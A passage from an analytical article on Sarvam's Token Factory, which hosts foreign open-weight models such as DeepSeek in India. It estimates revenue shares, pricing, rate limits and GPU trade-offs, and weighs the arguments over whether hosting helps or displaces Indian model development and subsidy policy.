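No token volume for Sarvam's own models seems to be public. The nearest figure is for API calls. Kumar said in a September speech that Sarvam served 400 million a day, according to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026). At the end of July, the company had put the number at 10 million. Either traffic grew fortyfold in about six weeks, perhaps because of DeepSeek, or Sarvam counted different things. Calls can't be converted into tokens, because a call may be anything from a translated sentence to an 80,000-token loan file.

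Sarvam's voice business is easier to value. Kumar said it had handled 350 million minutes of voice AI in twelve months. Those minutes would be worth ₹17 crore at the list price for transcription, ₹0.49 a minute, or ₹105 crore at the starting price for voice agents, ₹3 a minute. The true figure is probably nearer ₹17 crore, because Dhruvaraj reports 500,000 hours of transcription a month, which alone comes to 360 million minutes a year. Even so, Sarvam's own speech models may earn the company about as much as DeepSeek does.

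Sarvam's price changes in late November suggest that it has more pricing power in speech than in language models. Between 24 and 26 November it doubled the list price of Bulbul v4 Flash, a speech generator, from ₹1 to ₹2 per 1,000 characters, and cut the listed output price of Sarvam 105B, a language model, from ₹60 to ₹25 per million tokens. Language models have to compete with Chinese models whose weights are free, while fewer companies offer natural-sounding speech in Odia.

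### Who gets the customer's money

If an Indian company spends ₹100 to have DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read documents once, about ₹62 pays for GPUs, based on the estimates above. If Sarvam rents the GPUs, that money goes to a data-centre operator, which must cover its hardware costs. Assuming each GPU costs $40,000, including servers and networking, and is rented out for five years at ₹134.10 an hour, hardware costs take up about 61% of the rent.

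| Recipient | Share of ₹100 |
|---|---|
| Sarvam, for staff, other costs and profit | ₹38 |
| Data-centre operator, for power, buildings, staff and profit | ₹24 |
| Hardware makers, mainly Nvidia | ₹38 |
| DeepSeek | ₹0 |

Sarvam doesn't have to pay DeepSeek if DeepSeek has kept the MIT licence it used for its main 2025 models. DeepSeek may still gain indirectly if Indian developers get used to its models. Nvidia benefits both from selling the chips and from owning shares in Sarvam.

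Customers who use a foreign company's API send abroad nearly all of each ₹100 they spend. Hosting in India keeps perhaps ₹62 of it in the country, which is a real economic gain, though some of Sarvam's profit will go to foreign investors. Critics who fear that Token Factory sends Indian money to China are wrong about which country receives it.

Sarvam may not keep ₹38 for long, because any competitor can download the same weights. Yotta, an Indian cloud company that has supplied Sarvam with GPUs, sells a similar service. Yotta calls it "an AI Token Factory" and bills by the token or GPU-minute, according to Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Rivals can also host Sarvam 105B, since its weights are free. If Sarvam wants to earn more from its next model than from DeepSeek's, it will be tempted to keep the weights private.

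### How hosting could help

Besides income, hosting gives Sarvam practice in serving models efficiently, which involves grouping requests from many customers, managing the cache and rewriting the small programs that run on the GPU. Sarvam had already done some of this work for its own models, partly with NVIDIA's help, and NVIDIA reports a speed gain of 2.8 times in one of its tests. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model, Claims Gemini Flash-Lite Performance* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's claim that it has since doubled the speed at which one GPU generates text with Sarvam 105B. Experience with DeepSeek's heavy traffic may have contributed, although Sarvam hasn't said so.

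Hosting foreign models also brings in customers who wouldn't have come for an Indian model alone. A software company that uses Kimi through Token Factory has already approved Sarvam as a supplier and connected its software, so it can test Sarvam's next model by changing the model name in its code.

The catalogue could also let Sarvam concentrate on Indian languages. Sarvam warns in its documentation that the open-source models it hosts are "not tuned for Indian languages" and recommends its own for that work. It suggests a hosted model for jobs its own can't do, such as reading images. This advice is partly salesmanship, since Gemma beat Sarvam 105B on several Indian-language tests. But if customers mostly follow it, the foreign models will complement Sarvam's own.

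### How hosting could replace Indian models

Sarvam's current prices may encourage the company, and any salesperson with a revenue target, to favour DeepSeek over its own model. For documents read once, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash brings in ₹18.10 per million tokens and costs about ₹11.20 to serve, which leaves ₹6.90. Sarvam 105B does less arithmetic per token, so it should cost only about ₹7.20 to serve, but it brings in ₹11.50, which leaves ₹4.30.

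Sarvam's usage limits also push large customers toward foreign models. On the Growth plan, Sarvam allows 1,000 requests a minute to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but only 300 to Sarvam 105B. It attributes the lower limit to its own model's "compute requirements". That explanation is odd, because the DeepSeek model uses more active parameters for each token. Sarvam may have given its own model fewer GPUs. A customer with a contract can ask for a higher limit, but a growing startup that reaches the limit may switch to DeepSeek by changing the model name in its requests.

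Training and hosting could also compete for chips. Faisal reports that, according to Sarvam, its access to subsidised GPUs ended in March 2026, but Krishnan said in November that the government was still supporting work on the trillion-parameter model, perhaps in some other way. If Sarvam is now training on private chips, each chip it uses to host DeepSeek is unavailable for training the Indian model. Its roughly 2,000 Blackwell chips have the theoretical speed of about 4,500 H100s, and the three mixes in the first table would use between 4% and 35% of that capacity. The lowest share would barely affect training, but the highest could delay a training run by months.

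Engineers are probably harder to share between hosting and training, because the people best able to fix a failing GPU cluster are often the ones who would otherwise be training on it. When a service that handles hundreds of billions of tokens a day fails, customers complain immediately, but nobody outside the company notices if a training experiment slips by a week.

Finally, cheap foreign models could weaken political support for training Indian ones. An official who sees DeepSeek priced at ₹14 per million tokens may wonder why India should pay hundreds of crores to train something weaker. One answer is that DeepSeek may stop publishing its weights, but that risk is harder to explain than a low price.

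Amazon and Alibaba sell access to other developers' models and still train their own. Amazon has done so through its Bedrock service since 2023, and Alibaba's cloud business offers DeepSeek alongside its own Qwen models. Together AI released its own RedPajama language models in 2023 but is now known mainly for running other developers' models. Its example is the more worrying one for Sarvam, which can't pay for training out of other businesses as Amazon and Alibaba can.

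### How to tell which is happening

Better evidence would have to come from Sarvam's own records.

| What to check | If hosting supports Indian models | If hosting replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training, in rupees and GPU-hours | Rises with hosting income | Stalls while hosting grows |
| Customers who used Sarvam 105B before the launch | Keep it, perhaps adding a foreign model for other work | Move the same work to DeepSeek |
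| The engineers who trained Sarvam 105B | Work on its successor | Work mainly on serving |
| Sarvam's own products | Keep using its models | Switch to foreign ones |

Sarvam's products pass the last check for now. The company built its assistant, Indus, on the 105B model and its voice agents, Samvaad, on the 30B model. 葉 reports that Sarvam has added the November upgrade to both product lines.

Indian models' share of all tokens served would also be useful, but it is easy to misread. Agents that reread cached text would inflate DeepSeek's share, so it's better to compare revenue or to count only output tokens and uncached input tokens. A falling share also wouldn't prove that foreign models were replacing Indian ones. If Sarvam 105B's traffic doubled while DeepSeek's grew tenfold, Sarvam's share would fall even though its model was being used more.

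MeitY could ask Sarvam for these figures every quarter, since the government supports the company and expects to own part of it. The public will have to judge mainly by what Sarvam releases. On 22 November Kumar promised several new models for vision, speech and small devices within two weeks, so the first test is whether they are out by 6 December.

### Do champions make an industry?

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think the argument about Sarvam's catalogue misses a larger failure. They want the government to use industrial policy to make "millions of experiments" possible in every part of the AI business, and to accept that many will fail. The IndiaAI Mission instead has committees choose who gets subsidised computing.

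Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 subsidy approvals up to 8 October. Sixteen of them went to builders of foundation models and made up ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore committed, or 83%. Government bodies received 12.5%. Researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%, and some of them got ₹18.

A defender of the mission can reply that large models need large grants. If the model-builders' money had been divided equally among all 304 approvals, each would have received about ₹3.5 crore. That is 1.4% of the GPU bill for Sarvam's first two large models, and too little to train a 105-billion-parameter model.

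But India didn't have to choose, because many of the mission's GPUs were idle and increasing the researchers' subsidy tenfold would have cost only about ₹91 crore more. A student who finds a cheaper way to train models in Marathi could help every Indian developer, including Sarvam, so ₹18 grants are a false economy.

More GPU subsidies wouldn't fill all the gaps the two writers describe. A startup that tests the security of inference providers needs customers far more than it needs GPUs. The government could create those customers by requiring independent tests of any provider that handles bank or hospital data.

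Token Factory also supplies inference infrastructure, which they say India needs. ₹18 buys roughly a million tokens of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a small company can now build a product without owning a GPU. But it may end up competing with its supplier, because Sarvam sells its own voice agents and office assistant.

They also want entrepreneurs to be free to change direction when their first assumptions prove wrong, but they hold that a subsidised company must answer for the abilities it was expected to develop. The government can uphold both principles if Sarvam sells whatever it likes while it keeps building the models it took support for, but would have to choose between them if Sarvam stopped building models and only hosted them.

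Bordoloi is more hopeful and thinks inference revenue will keep Sarvam in business while "the harder work of foundational research continues". The estimates here support a weaker claim. Hosting probably brings in some money, but investors will decide whether the research continues.

He also argues that India shouldn't try to copy OpenAI or DeepSeek, because the race is crowded, expensive and too fast for a newcomer. He would rather it follow the example of the internet era, when India built a huge services industry on technology invented elsewhere. HCLTech, which came out of that industry, is now one of Sarvam's largest investors.

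These two arguments are in tension. If India can't catch up, Sarvam has less reason to spend its hosting income on frontier models and could instead spend it on applications or speech. The services industry also created millions of jobs without giving India control of the operating systems and clouds its engineers worked on. Bordoloi can reasonably call that a success, but it is close to what Raghavan told his audience in Bengaluru to avoid.
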